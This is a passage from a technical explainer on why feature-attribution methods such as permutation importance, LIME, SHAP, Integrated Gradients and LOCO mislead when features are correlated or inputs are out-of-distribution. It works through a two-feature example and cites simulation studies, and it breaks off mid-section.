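# Why feature-attribution explanations fail on correlated features and out-of-distribution inputs

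## What does an attribution score claim, and what would make it wrong?

A machine-learning model takes a row of numbers describing a case and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a patient has influenza. Each number is a feature, which might represent a patient's age, the presence of a word in an email or the brightness of a pixel. Feature-attribution methods are meant to explain the model's predictions by giving each feature a score for its part in a prediction or in the model's accuracy. "Attribution" can mean either the method or the scores.

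A local score explains one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, the absence of fatigue gets a negative one, and a doctor can compare these scores with what she knows about flu. A global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Age might strongly affect a mortality model's predictions on average but barely affect its prediction for one patient, so neither kind of score can replace the other.

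Attribution scores are hard to trust when features are correlated or inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), and both are common. "Correlated" here means that features carry information about one another through any kind of statistical dependence, as waist circumference and body-mass index do. OOD inputs are unlike the data used to train the model.

### How four common methods compute a score

Permutation importance is a global method, which Breiman, in *Random Forests*, proposed in 2001 for models that combine the votes of many decision trees. Take data with known outcomes and measure the model's error. Then shuffle one feature's column, so that each row receives some other row's value, and measure the error again. The rise is the feature's score. If $L$ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), $y_i$ the outcome in row $i$, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ that row after the shuffling of feature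 $j$, the score is

$$VI_j = \sum_i \left[ L(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})) - L(y_i, f(x_i)) \right].$$

Breiman trained a random forest on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress to predict each member's party from 16 yes-or-no votes. Shuffling the values of one vote tripled the error. A forest trained on that vote alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, scores features by how the model behaves near one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity"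 and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The high scores went to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In the version for models the players are features and the payoff is the prediction. Imagine revealing the features of one input to the model one at a time, in random order. Each time the expected prediction moves, and a feature's Shapley value is the average movement at its turn, over all possible orders. A model with $d$ features has $d!$ such orders. If $B_R$ is the set of features revealed before feature $i$ in order $R$, and $B_R^{+i}$ is the same set with $i$ added, the formula is

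$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{R} \left( v(B_R^{+i}) - v(B_R) \right).$$

The value function $v$ defines the model's output when only some features are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so $v$ has to fill them in. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of applying the formula produce very different scores. With all of these methods, the scores add up to the prediction minus a reference value, usually the average prediction, a property called efficiency.

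Integrated Gradients applies to models such as neural networks, for which one can compute a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input is a poor score by itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that feature accounts for the entire output. Their remedy is to start from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, for instance), to move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and to add up the gradients on the way:

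$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(z_t)\, dt, \qquad z_t = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x.$$

Here $z_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the path, and $g_i(z_t)$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to feature $i$ at that point. These scores also have the efficiency property, so they sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

### Every score is a comparison

Each of the four procedures compares the real input with one in which something is missing or changed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation tests, all simulate removing features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they track, and how they summarise the results as one number per feature. Integrated Gradients is not among the 26 because it works through infinitesimal changes, but its baseline also represents the absence of features.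 Sundararajan and colleagues defend the baseline by pointing out that when people blame something on a cause, they are comparing it with what happens without that cause.

An attribution score has no meaning unless we know what the input was compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). Both calculations are correct. The scores differ because the second baseline already has $x_1$ at its final value, so there is no change in $x_1$ to credit. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. This seems right, and it means that two methods can disagree without either being faulty.

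### A running example

An example we can work out by hand makes the failures in later sections easier to follow. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be jointly normal features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.9. They could be rescaled waist circumference and body-mass index. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. It predicts an outcome $y$, which equals $x_1$ plus random noise unrelated to either feature.

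*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) simulates an outcome that depends on one feature but not on a second feature that has a 0.9 correlation with the first. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same model with two binary features that always have the same value.

Suppose the input is (2, 2). The model returns 2, the average prediction is 0, and the scores have to account for the difference.

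- Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ at every point on the path.
- A Shapley value that fills in unknown features from their overall distribution also gives 2 and 0. Revealing $x_1$ moves the expected prediction from 0 to 2 whether it comes first or second, and revealing $x_2$ never moves it.
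- LIME gives 2 and 0 as well, if it represents an absent feature by the value 0.
- Permutation importance, with squared error as the loss, gives $x_1$ a global score of 2 per row. That is the average squared difference between two unrelated draws of a quantity with variance 1. Shuffling $x_2$ changes nothing, so its score is 0.

The agreement is only partial, because a Shapley value that fills in unknown features with values likely given the known ones would score $x_1$ at 1.1 and $x_2$ at 0.9.

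### Two ways in which OOD inputs enter

The explainer itself may create out-of-distribution inputs. Shuffling, masking and filling in all produce synthetic inputs, and when features are correlated, many of these resemble nothing in the data. In the running example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 1 in about one in forty real rows, but in nearly half the rows after $x_2$ is shuffled. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model includes both pregnancy status and gender, permutation importance will score pregnancy status by evaluating pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

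For $f = x_1$ this does no harm, because the formula is the same everywhere. But training data constrain a flexible model only in regions that contain data. For example, $x_1$ and the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ typically differ by about 0.2 on real rows, so both might fit a noisy training set about equally well. At the synthetic input (2, −2), the first returns 2 and the second returns 0. A score that uses the model's output at such points depends on extrapolation, and Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call importance methods that shuffle without restriction flawed for this reason. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that the mixed inputs used to compute Shapley values could lead to artefacts, and Sarpong and Commey note that the straight path of Integrated Gradients can begin outside the data when the baseline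 is zero.

The input being explained may also be unusual itself, such as a scan from a new machine or a patient from a population absent from the training data. Suppose that a real patient has the values (2, −2). The model returns 2, and Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) credits all of it to $x_1$, which accurately describes what the model did. But the prediction is doubtful because hardly anything in the training data supports it. A good explanation may therefore accompany a bad prediction, the reverse of what can happen with synthetic inputs, and someone looking only at the scores could not tell.

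When an attribution looks wrong, experiments can't easily show whether the fault lies in the altered data, the model or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of mixed up these effects, so they judged methods by axioms, which are formal properties that any attribution should have.

### Three standards of correctness

Axioms rule out some bad attributions but do not determine the right one. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, object that the designers of several popular methods specified an algorithm without specifying the problem it should solve, so the only definition of success is the method itself. In practice, people judge attributions by at least three standards, often without saying which.

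**The model standard** concerns what this model computes. If the function does not depend on a feature, that feature's score must be zero, whatever the data look like. Janzing and colleagues make this precise by separating an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Only those numbers cause the output, and one can set them to any value without changing the object. Researchers usually call agreement with this standard faithfulness, although they test it in several ways that may disagree.

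**The world standard** concerns how the features relate to the outcome, regardless of how a particular model uses them. A biologist who trains a model on gene measurements may care less about the model than about which genes are associated with the response to a drug. Some users also want to know which feature to change in order to change the outcome, but Haufe and colleagues stress that attribution methods cannot reliably answer that causal question.

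Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested both needs with two versions of the Shapley value: interventional values, which fill in unknown features independently of the known ones, and conditional values, which fill them in with values that are likely given the known ones. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's top-scoring features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional scores. They then took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a sparse linear model. Here the conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes. The experiments show that a ranking can serve one purpose well and another badly, but both used linear or logistic models, so they are weak evidence about which version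 to prefer for a neural network.

**The retraining standard** concerns what would happen if the model were trained again. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) removes a feature, trains a new model on the rest and records the loss in accuracy. This is the relevant number for a hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a blood test. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out that such a measure is "a function of two prediction models rather than one", so it does not show how much either model relies on the feature.

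Breiman had already seen shuffling and refitting give different results on a diabetes dataset. Shuffling ranked variable 2 as the most important and variable 8 second. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead, which ranked lower, reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation was that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, so the full forest uses it but a new forest can do without it.

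The running example allows all three standards to be put in the same unit, mean squared error.

| Standard | What the number measures | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rise in error when the feature is shuffled and the model stays fixed | 2 | 0 |
| World | Fall in error from predicting with this feature alone instead of with no features | 1 | 0.81 |
| Retraining | Rise in error when the best model is refitted without the feature | 0.19 | 0 |

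The score of 0 for $x_2$ is exactly right about the model, and right about retraining, since $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is available. It is badly wrong as a statement about the world, because someone who knew only $x_2$ could remove 81% of the error that $x_1$ would remove. The score of 2 for $x_1$ is also correct for the model, but it is more than ten times the error added by removing $x_1$ and refitting, because the new model would use $0.9x_2$ in its place. The conditional Shapley value of 0.9 for $x_2$ is wrong as a claim about the model, but it is a reasonable reflection of what $x_2$ reveals about the outcome.

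Suppose the outcome now equals $x_2$ plus noise, while $f$ still returns $x_1$, perhaps because $x_2$ was missing from the training data. The scores from LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do not change, because none of these calculations uses the outcome. They are still right about the model, but a reader who took them as a guide to the outcome would pick the stand-in, $x_1$, and dismiss $x_2$, the feature that generates the outcome. Retraining with both features would reverse the ranking. The best new model would use only $x_2$, so dropping $x_2$ would raise the loss by 0.19, and dropping $x_1$ would not change it.

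## Why can shuffling a correlated feature make it look too important?

Shuffling $x_2$ in the running example creates many rows unlike any in the training data. The model still returns a prediction for each of these rows, and that prediction depends on how its learning algorithm extrapolates to regions without training data. If the predictions are poor, the error goes up, and permutation importance counts the whole increase as the importance of $x_2$.

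Hooker and Mentch proposed this mechanism, extrapolation, to explain inflated scores that statisticians had been reporting for more than a decade. The later journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), concludes that such methods can "vastly over-emphasize correlated features".

In some datasets, shuffling one feature creates rows that no real input could produce, because another feature is calculated from it. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) deals with telescopes that detect gamma rays by the flashes of light they cause in the atmosphere. One feature of each recorded image is its density, the logarithm of its brightness divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling only the width creates rows in which the density no longer matches the brightness, width and length.

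### How many shuffled points are unrealistic?

In the running example, the real values of $x_1$ for a given $x_2$ cluster around $0.9x_2$, with a conditional variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ and a standard deviation of 0.436. Let $r = x_1 - 0.9x_2$ be a row's offset from the line $x_1 = 0.9x_2$. In real data, about 5% of rows have $|r| > 0.872$, which is more than two conditional standard deviations.

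Shuffling makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent, so their variances add. The variance of $r$ becomes $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$ and its standard deviation 1.345. The old limit of 0.872 is now only 0.648 standard deviations from zero. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$P(|r| > 0.872) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.872}{1.345}\right)\right] = 2\left[1 - \Phi(0.648)\right] \approx 0.52.$$

About 52% of the shuffled points therefore lie more than two conditional standard deviations from the line, compared with 5% of real points. Nearly one in five lies more than four away, compared with about one in 16,000 real points. The problem shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. The share of shuffled points beyond two standard deviations is 29% at a correlation of 0.75, 12% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.25, which is hardly more than in real data.

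Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, measured this extrapolation in random forests. Each decision tree in a forest uses thresholds to split the training data into small groups called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the leaf where a new row lands. They calculated how far each shuffled row was from the training rows in its leaf, and compared this with the distance after shuffling a feature of pure noise. In simulations with 500 rows, shuffling features with a correlation of 0.75 left rows clearly further from the training rows than shuffling the noise feature did, and the correlated features' importance scores were well above a benchmark. A group of features with a correlation of 0.25 showed little inflation in importance.

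Nonlinear dependence can also inflate the scores. Foote and Krizanc set $x_1 = \sin\theta$ and $x_2 = \cos\theta$ for a random angle $\theta$. The features have zero correlation, but all real points lie on a circle, and shuffling moves them off it. Both scores came out too high. The benchmark in these comparisons shuffles a feature only among similar rows, which lowers the scores of correlated features by design, so the gap between the scores and the benchmark may overstate the inflation. The distance measurements do not depend on the benchmark.

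### What the score should be for a linear model

To call a score inflated, one needs to know the right score. Hooker and Mentch supply it for linear models with a short theorem. If least squares gives feature $j$ the coefficient $\hat\beta_j$, then its expected permutation importance on the training data, with squared error as the loss, is

$$E[VI_j] = 2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2.$$

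Shuffling feature $j$ changes a prediction by $\hat\beta_j$ times the change in that feature, because every other term stays the same. The squared difference between two random draws from a column averages twice the column's variance. The model's existing errors don't affect the score, since least squares leaves them uncorrelated with every feature. The score therefore depends only on the feature's coefficient and variance, not on its correlation with other features. In the running example both are 1, which gives the score of 2 per row.

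A linear model also extrapolates, but its predictions at impossible points follow the same straight-line formula, so they add no new kind of error.

The theorem concerns the model's coefficients, which may be slightly wrong. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, showed that an irrelevant but correlated feature can then keep a positive score however many test rows are used. Suppose the outcome in the running example is exactly $x_1$, but training on a small dataset produced the model $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$. On real rows, its mean squared error is $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are usually close. Shuffling $x_2$ raises the error to $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$. The irrelevant feature therefore gets a score of 0.018, which is small but will be statistically significant with enough test rows.

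Chamma and colleagues used deep neural networks on simulated data with 300 rows and 100 features. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.8, tests based on ordinary shuffling flagged irrelevant features as important more often than the intended 5% of the time. Shuffling still ranked the features about as well as a conditional method that kept to 5%. It may therefore be adequate for a rough ranking, but it will mislead anyone who treats each positive score as a discovery.

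### What happens with flexible models

Hooker and Mentch tested the mechanism with ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an outcome generated by

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. All features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. Since a uniform feature on this range has variance 1/12, the theorem gives the score each feature should have, and the correlation doesn't affect that score.

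| Features | Coefficient | Correct score per row | Correct rank (10 = most important) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | tied for 4 to 8 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hooker and Mentch generated 50 datasets of 2,000 rows at each correlation level and trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden nodes and a linear model on each dataset. When the features were independent, all three models ranked them correctly, including the five-way tie. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still ranked them correctly, but the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, even though all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient.

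Flexible models got the order right without correlation, and a linear model got it right with correlation. The inflation needs both.

More data reduces this error but doesn't always remove it. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch reduced the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that both should rank below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation tended to lift the pair above the three stronger features. When the correlation was weak, the error disappeared in larger samples, presumably because some real rows appear in the sparse regions. When the correlation was strong, the pair's average rank fell as the sample grew but never dropped below 5, while the correct average is 4. At a correlation of 0.9, the corners stay almost empty even with thousands of rows.

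Hooker and Mentch also compared scores on real data, using a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under the usual permutation score but low when they shuffled temperature and trained a new forest. A screening procedure based on the usual score might have kept temperature and discarded the year. This comparison is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the right scores and because retraining measures something different.

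### How a tree fills an empty corner

A smaller experiment shows where the extra importance comes from. Hooker and Mentch generated 200 rows with two features, again uniform with a correlation parameter of 0.9, and an outcome equal to $x_1$ plus a little noise. They trained a random forest and repeated this 100 times. Since $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome, its importance score should be 0, but it was above 0.

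Suppose a real row at (0.9, 0.9) has an outcome of about 0.9. Shuffling $x_2$ may move it to (0.9, 0.1), in a corner without training data. Each tree still makes a prediction there, using a rectangular leaf that extends far enough to include some training rows. If the leaf extends upwards, it reaches rows near (0.9, 0.9) and the tree predicts about 0.9, which is correct. If it extends to the left, it reaches rows near (0.1, 0.1) and the tree predicts about 0.1. If a quarter of the trees predict 0.1 and the rest predict 0.9, the forest's average is 0.7 and the squared error at that point is 0.04. All of that error is attributed to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

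Trees have leaves of the second kind because the tests "$x_1$ is below 0.3" and "$x_2$ is below 0.3" sort the training rows in almost the same way, so the data don't strongly favour either test. A random forest also often allows a split to use only a random selection of the features. The choice of test barely matters on real rows, but it decides the prediction in the corner around (0.9, 0.1). If the data had covered the whole square, the leaf there would have contained nearby rows with outcomes close to 0.9.

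This explains only part of the ten-feature result, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both affect the outcome equally. If the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, its true value at (0.9, 0.1) is 1.0, and trees that predict about 1.8 or 0.2 there can average to that value. Hooker and Mentch therefore add a second cause. Two correlated features that push the outcome in the same direction produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often and follow their effect more closely near the edges of the data, where forests usually flatten it.

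Neural networks fail in a less regular way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the two-feature problem and found that their predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the data. This variation raises the importance score even if the networks are right on average. Adding a random error with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ to a prediction raises its expected squared error by $s^2$, because errors in opposite directions do not cancel once they are squared.

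However, when Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test at a correlation of 0.9, they found inflated scores for the random forest but not for the neural network. Their network had a mean squared error of about 0.01, equal to the variance of the noise, so it had essentially recovered the linear formula and could extend it correctly into the corners. The forest's error was 0.12. The two research teams trained their networks with different software, and neither experiment shows why their results disagree. Still, the disagreement suggests that a model's flexibility matters only when it lets the model extrapolate badly. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Permutation scores agreed closely with those from the paper's own method, which avoids empty regions, when the model extrapolated well, but were less reliable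 when it did not.

### Earlier findings with random forests

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had already described the inflation and offered two reasons for it. They simulated twelve features. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0 and were not correlated with any other feature. The two groups should have received matching scores, but the correlated group scored much higher.

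One reason is that the first split in a tree considers each feature by itself, so it can select a feature because of that feature's correlation with others. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) quantify this for the same design in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. The fourth feature has a coefficient of 0, but its correlation with the outcome is 0.78 because it is correlated with three features whose coefficients add up to 12. The fifth feature has a coefficient of −5, but its correlation with the outcome is only −0.36. The first split will therefore favour the fourth feature over the fifth.

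The other reason Strobl and colleagues give is that shuffling a feature breaks not only its link to the outcome, which is the link of interest, but also its link to all the other features. Breaking either link can produce a positive score. This is close to the extrapolation account, although Strobl and colleagues describe it in terms of a statistical test's assumptions and did not examine what the forest predicts at the new points.

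Nicodemus and colleagues ran the simulation with 2,000 rows and 500 repetitions, and added a version in which no feature affected the outcome. There, the correlated features gained a negligible 0.014 or so. This fits the mechanism, since a forest that has found no pattern has little to extrapolate. They also questioned whether "bias" is always the right word. In a genetic study, neighbouring markers are correlated because they lie close together on the chromosome, and high scores for a whole cluster can help to locate the variant responsible. This defence works by the world standard, under which a good stand-in deserves some credit, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which markers the model needs or how it uses them.

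The effect on a real ranking can be modest. Strobl and colleagues trained a forest on 310 amino-acid sequences with 104 features. Ordinary shuffling ranked two features that were correlated with influential ones 8th and 9th, and a third feature 11th. Shuffling within groups of similar rows moved the third feature to 7th, ahead of both.

### LIME and SHAP use similar points

Interventional Shapley values, which most SHAP software computes, have the same problem as permutation importance, and explainers that mask words or image patches have a related one. To explain the input (2, 2) in the running example, the interventional method pairs $x_1 = 2$ with values of $x_2$ from all patients. Real patients with $x_1 = 2$ have values of $x_2$ around 1.8, and 95% of them are between about 0.93 and 2.67. Only 17% of the values drawn from the whole dataset fall in that range, so 83% of the synthetic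 inputs are unrealistic by the two-standard-deviation rule. This is higher than the 52% for shuffling because (2, 2) is near the edge of the data.

LIME creates its samples in much the same way. According to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), the version for tables keeps some features of the input and replaces the others with sampled or reference values. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) explains that the algorithm divides each feature's range into bins, for example at the quartiles, and draws a new value for each feature separately. However strongly two features are correlated in the training data, "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling". With quartile bins, one sample in 16 would combine the top quarter of $x_1$ with the bottom quarter of $x_2$, compared with fewer than one real row in 10,000 in the running example. *A study of data and label shift in the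 LIME framework* (2019) found statistically significant differences between LIME's samples and training data.

Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME from their criticism because, they argue, it describes the model close to real data. LIME gives distant samples less weight, which must reduce the problem, but a sample close to the input can still be unrealistic when the features are strongly correlated. The point (2, 0.5) is only 1.5 units from (2, 2), yet its $x_2$ is three conditional standard deviations below the usual value when $x_1 = 2$. How much such points affect the scores depends on how steeply the weights fall with distance.

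Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model can match the truth perfectly on real data but behave quite differently on these synthetic inputs, which may change its Shapley values drastically.

Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in the Boston housing data, which give house values in thousands of dollars for 506 areas. Their model was a linear regression with added terms for the products of pairs of features, so the theorem for purely linear models does not cover it. It predicted well on held-out data, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92. But shuffling the feature for residential zoning increased its mean squared error by about 220. The variance of house values is only 84, so with that feature shuffled, the model did far worse than one that always predicts the average.

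The SHAP values were no more sensible. For house 63, worth 8.8 and predicted at 6.0, the property-tax feature received a score of 448. Since the scores must add up to the prediction minus the average, or about −16.5, the other features' scores had to total roughly −465. Some of the synthetic inputs used to compute these scores had predicted values near −1,000, or minus one million dollars. The score of 448 may accurately reflect what the regression computes, but it doesn't explain how the model makes sensible predictions for real houses. The random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions can be wrong where there is no data but can't fall outside the range of those outcomes.

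## Why can a feature that matters get a low score when it is correlated with another?

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) scores a feature by retraining the model without it and measuring how much accuracy falls. LOCO creates no synthetic inputs, so it avoids the inflated scores that shuffling can cause. But when two features carry much the same information, the retrained model can use one in place of the other. Accuracy then barely falls, and the removed feature gets a low score even if the original model relied on it heavily.

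### How much a stand-in hides

Suppose the outcome is

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \text{noise},$$

where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Without $x_1$, the best guess at its value is $\rho x_2$. The new model therefore raises the coefficient of $x_2$ from $\beta_2$ to $\beta_2 + \rho\beta_1$. What it cannot recover is $\beta_1(x_1 - \rho x_2)$, and the variance of that remainder is the LOCO score:

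$$LOCO_1 = \beta_1^2 (1 - \rho^2).$$

With uncorrelated features the score is $\beta_1^2$. It falls to $0.75\beta_1^2$ at a correlation of 0.5, $0.19\beta_1^2$ at 0.9 and $0.02\beta_1^2$ at 0.99.

The scores of two correlated features can also add up to far less than the variance the features jointly explain. If both coefficients are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, LOCO gives each feature only 0.19, but dropping both would lose 3.8 units of explained variance, ten times the sum of their scores. A hospital reviewing two blood tests like these might wrongly conclude from the scores that it needs neither. It can drop one with little loss, but it then has to recompute the score of the other.

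LOCO gives two exact copies of a feature a score of zero, whatever their coefficients. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) adds a case in which one feature determines the other but not the reverse. Let $x_1 = x_2^2$, and let the outcome depend on $x_1$ alone. A flexible model predicts equally well without $x_1$, because it can square $x_2$, and without $x_2$, because it still has $x_1$. LOCO therefore scores both features at zero, although together they explain everything that can be explained about the outcome.

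Conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among similar rows to avoid unrealistic inputs, also gives correlated features low scores. Du and colleagues prove that, for squared error and a model that has learned the true average outcome, half the resulting rise in error equals the LOCO score. In the running example, ordinary permutation gives $x_1$ a score of 2, while conditional permutation gives it 0.38, which is twice the LOCO score of 0.19. An analyst who switches to conditional permutation to avoid inflated scores may therefore get scores that are too low.

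These low scores are correct by the retraining standard. They are useful for choosing which measurements to buy or keep, as Du and colleagues stress. But a low score is not evidence that the model makes little use of the feature, or that the feature has little to do with the outcome.

### A score that keeps shared information

Du and colleagues compared several measures in simulations with ten normally distributed features and 2,000 rows, using random forests and 100 repetitions. In the first simulation, the outcome was $5x_1$ plus noise, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, every measure picked out $x_1$. At 0.8, the scores for $x_1$ from LOCO and a normalised version of it shrank. The formula above gives a drop from 24 to 9, out of 25 units of explained variance.

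Shapley values worked better here. This version divides the model's accuracy among the features, instead of dividing a single prediction. It reveals the features in every order and scores each one by the average drop in squared error when it is revealed. Revealing $x_1$ before $x_2$ lowers the error by 25, and revealing it after $x_2$ lowers the error by 9, so its exact score is 17. The other 8 goes to $x_2$, which has no effect on the outcome but helps to predict it when $x_1$ is unknown.

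In the second simulation the outcome was $5\cos(x_1) + 5\cos(x_2)$ plus noise, so both features mattered equally. Du and colleagues report that the LOCO variants and the Shapley values all substantially underestimated their importance. At a correlation of 0.8, the two features together explain about 16.2 units of variance, but even a perfect LOCO calculation would give each only about 3. Exact Shapley values would give each 8.1, because the scores must add up to the total, so the Shapley shortfall must come from the estimation, which used random forests and 100 random samples, rather than the definition.

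The remedy that Du and colleagues propose, disentangled feature importance (DFI), has three steps:

1. Convert the correlated features into independent ones, changing them as little as possible.
2. Measure the importance of each new feature. None of them can stand in for another, so LOCO no longer understates them.
3. Pass each new feature's score back to the original features, according to how strongly each original varies with it.

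For the running example, the first step gives two independent features $z_1$ and $z_2$ with

$$x_1 = 0.847 z_1 + 0.531 z_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.531 z_1 + 0.847 z_2.$$

The model returns $x_1$, so the importance of $z_1$ is $0.847^2 = 0.718$ and that of $z_2$ is $0.531^2 = 0.282$. The same squared weights then convert these into scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$. $x_1$ gets $0.718 \times 0.718 + 0.282 \times 0.282 = 0.595$, and $x_2$ gets the remaining 0.405. LOCO gives 0.19 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

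DFI raises the low score of $x_1$, but it also gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the model ignores. This is reasonable by the world standard but wrong by the model standard. The scores also depend on how the first step separates the features. For two exact copies, Du and colleagues work through a version that gives each copy the whole shared signal, whereas the conversion used above would give each copy half as the correlation approached 1. They accept this dependence and describe DFI as a family of measures whose settings an analyst should report.

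They also applied DFI to 611 HIV samples, with 832 features in 14 groups, to study resistance to an antibody. The leading groups included the antibody's binding site and the sites correlated with it. An earlier analysis with a different measure had also pointed to the binding site. This agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows the correct division of credit among the groups.

### Two Shapley values for the same prediction

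The same problem arises when explaining a single prediction. In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the prediction at the input (1, 1) is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the scores must add up to 1. A Shapley calculation requires the value function for each set of known features, and the two versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known.

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
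|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | $\rho$ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only $x_2$ is known, the interventional version draws $x_1$ from its overall distribution, which has mean 0. The conditional version uses the values of $x_1$ that occur alongside $x_2 = 1$, which have mean $\rho$.

With two features there are two possible orders, and each score is the average of two steps. The interventional scores are

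$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0,$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \rho) = 1 - \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the feature that determines the prediction gets a conditional score of 0.55. The other 0.45 of its credit goes to a feature that the model never uses.

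Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional scores for any linear model with two such features:

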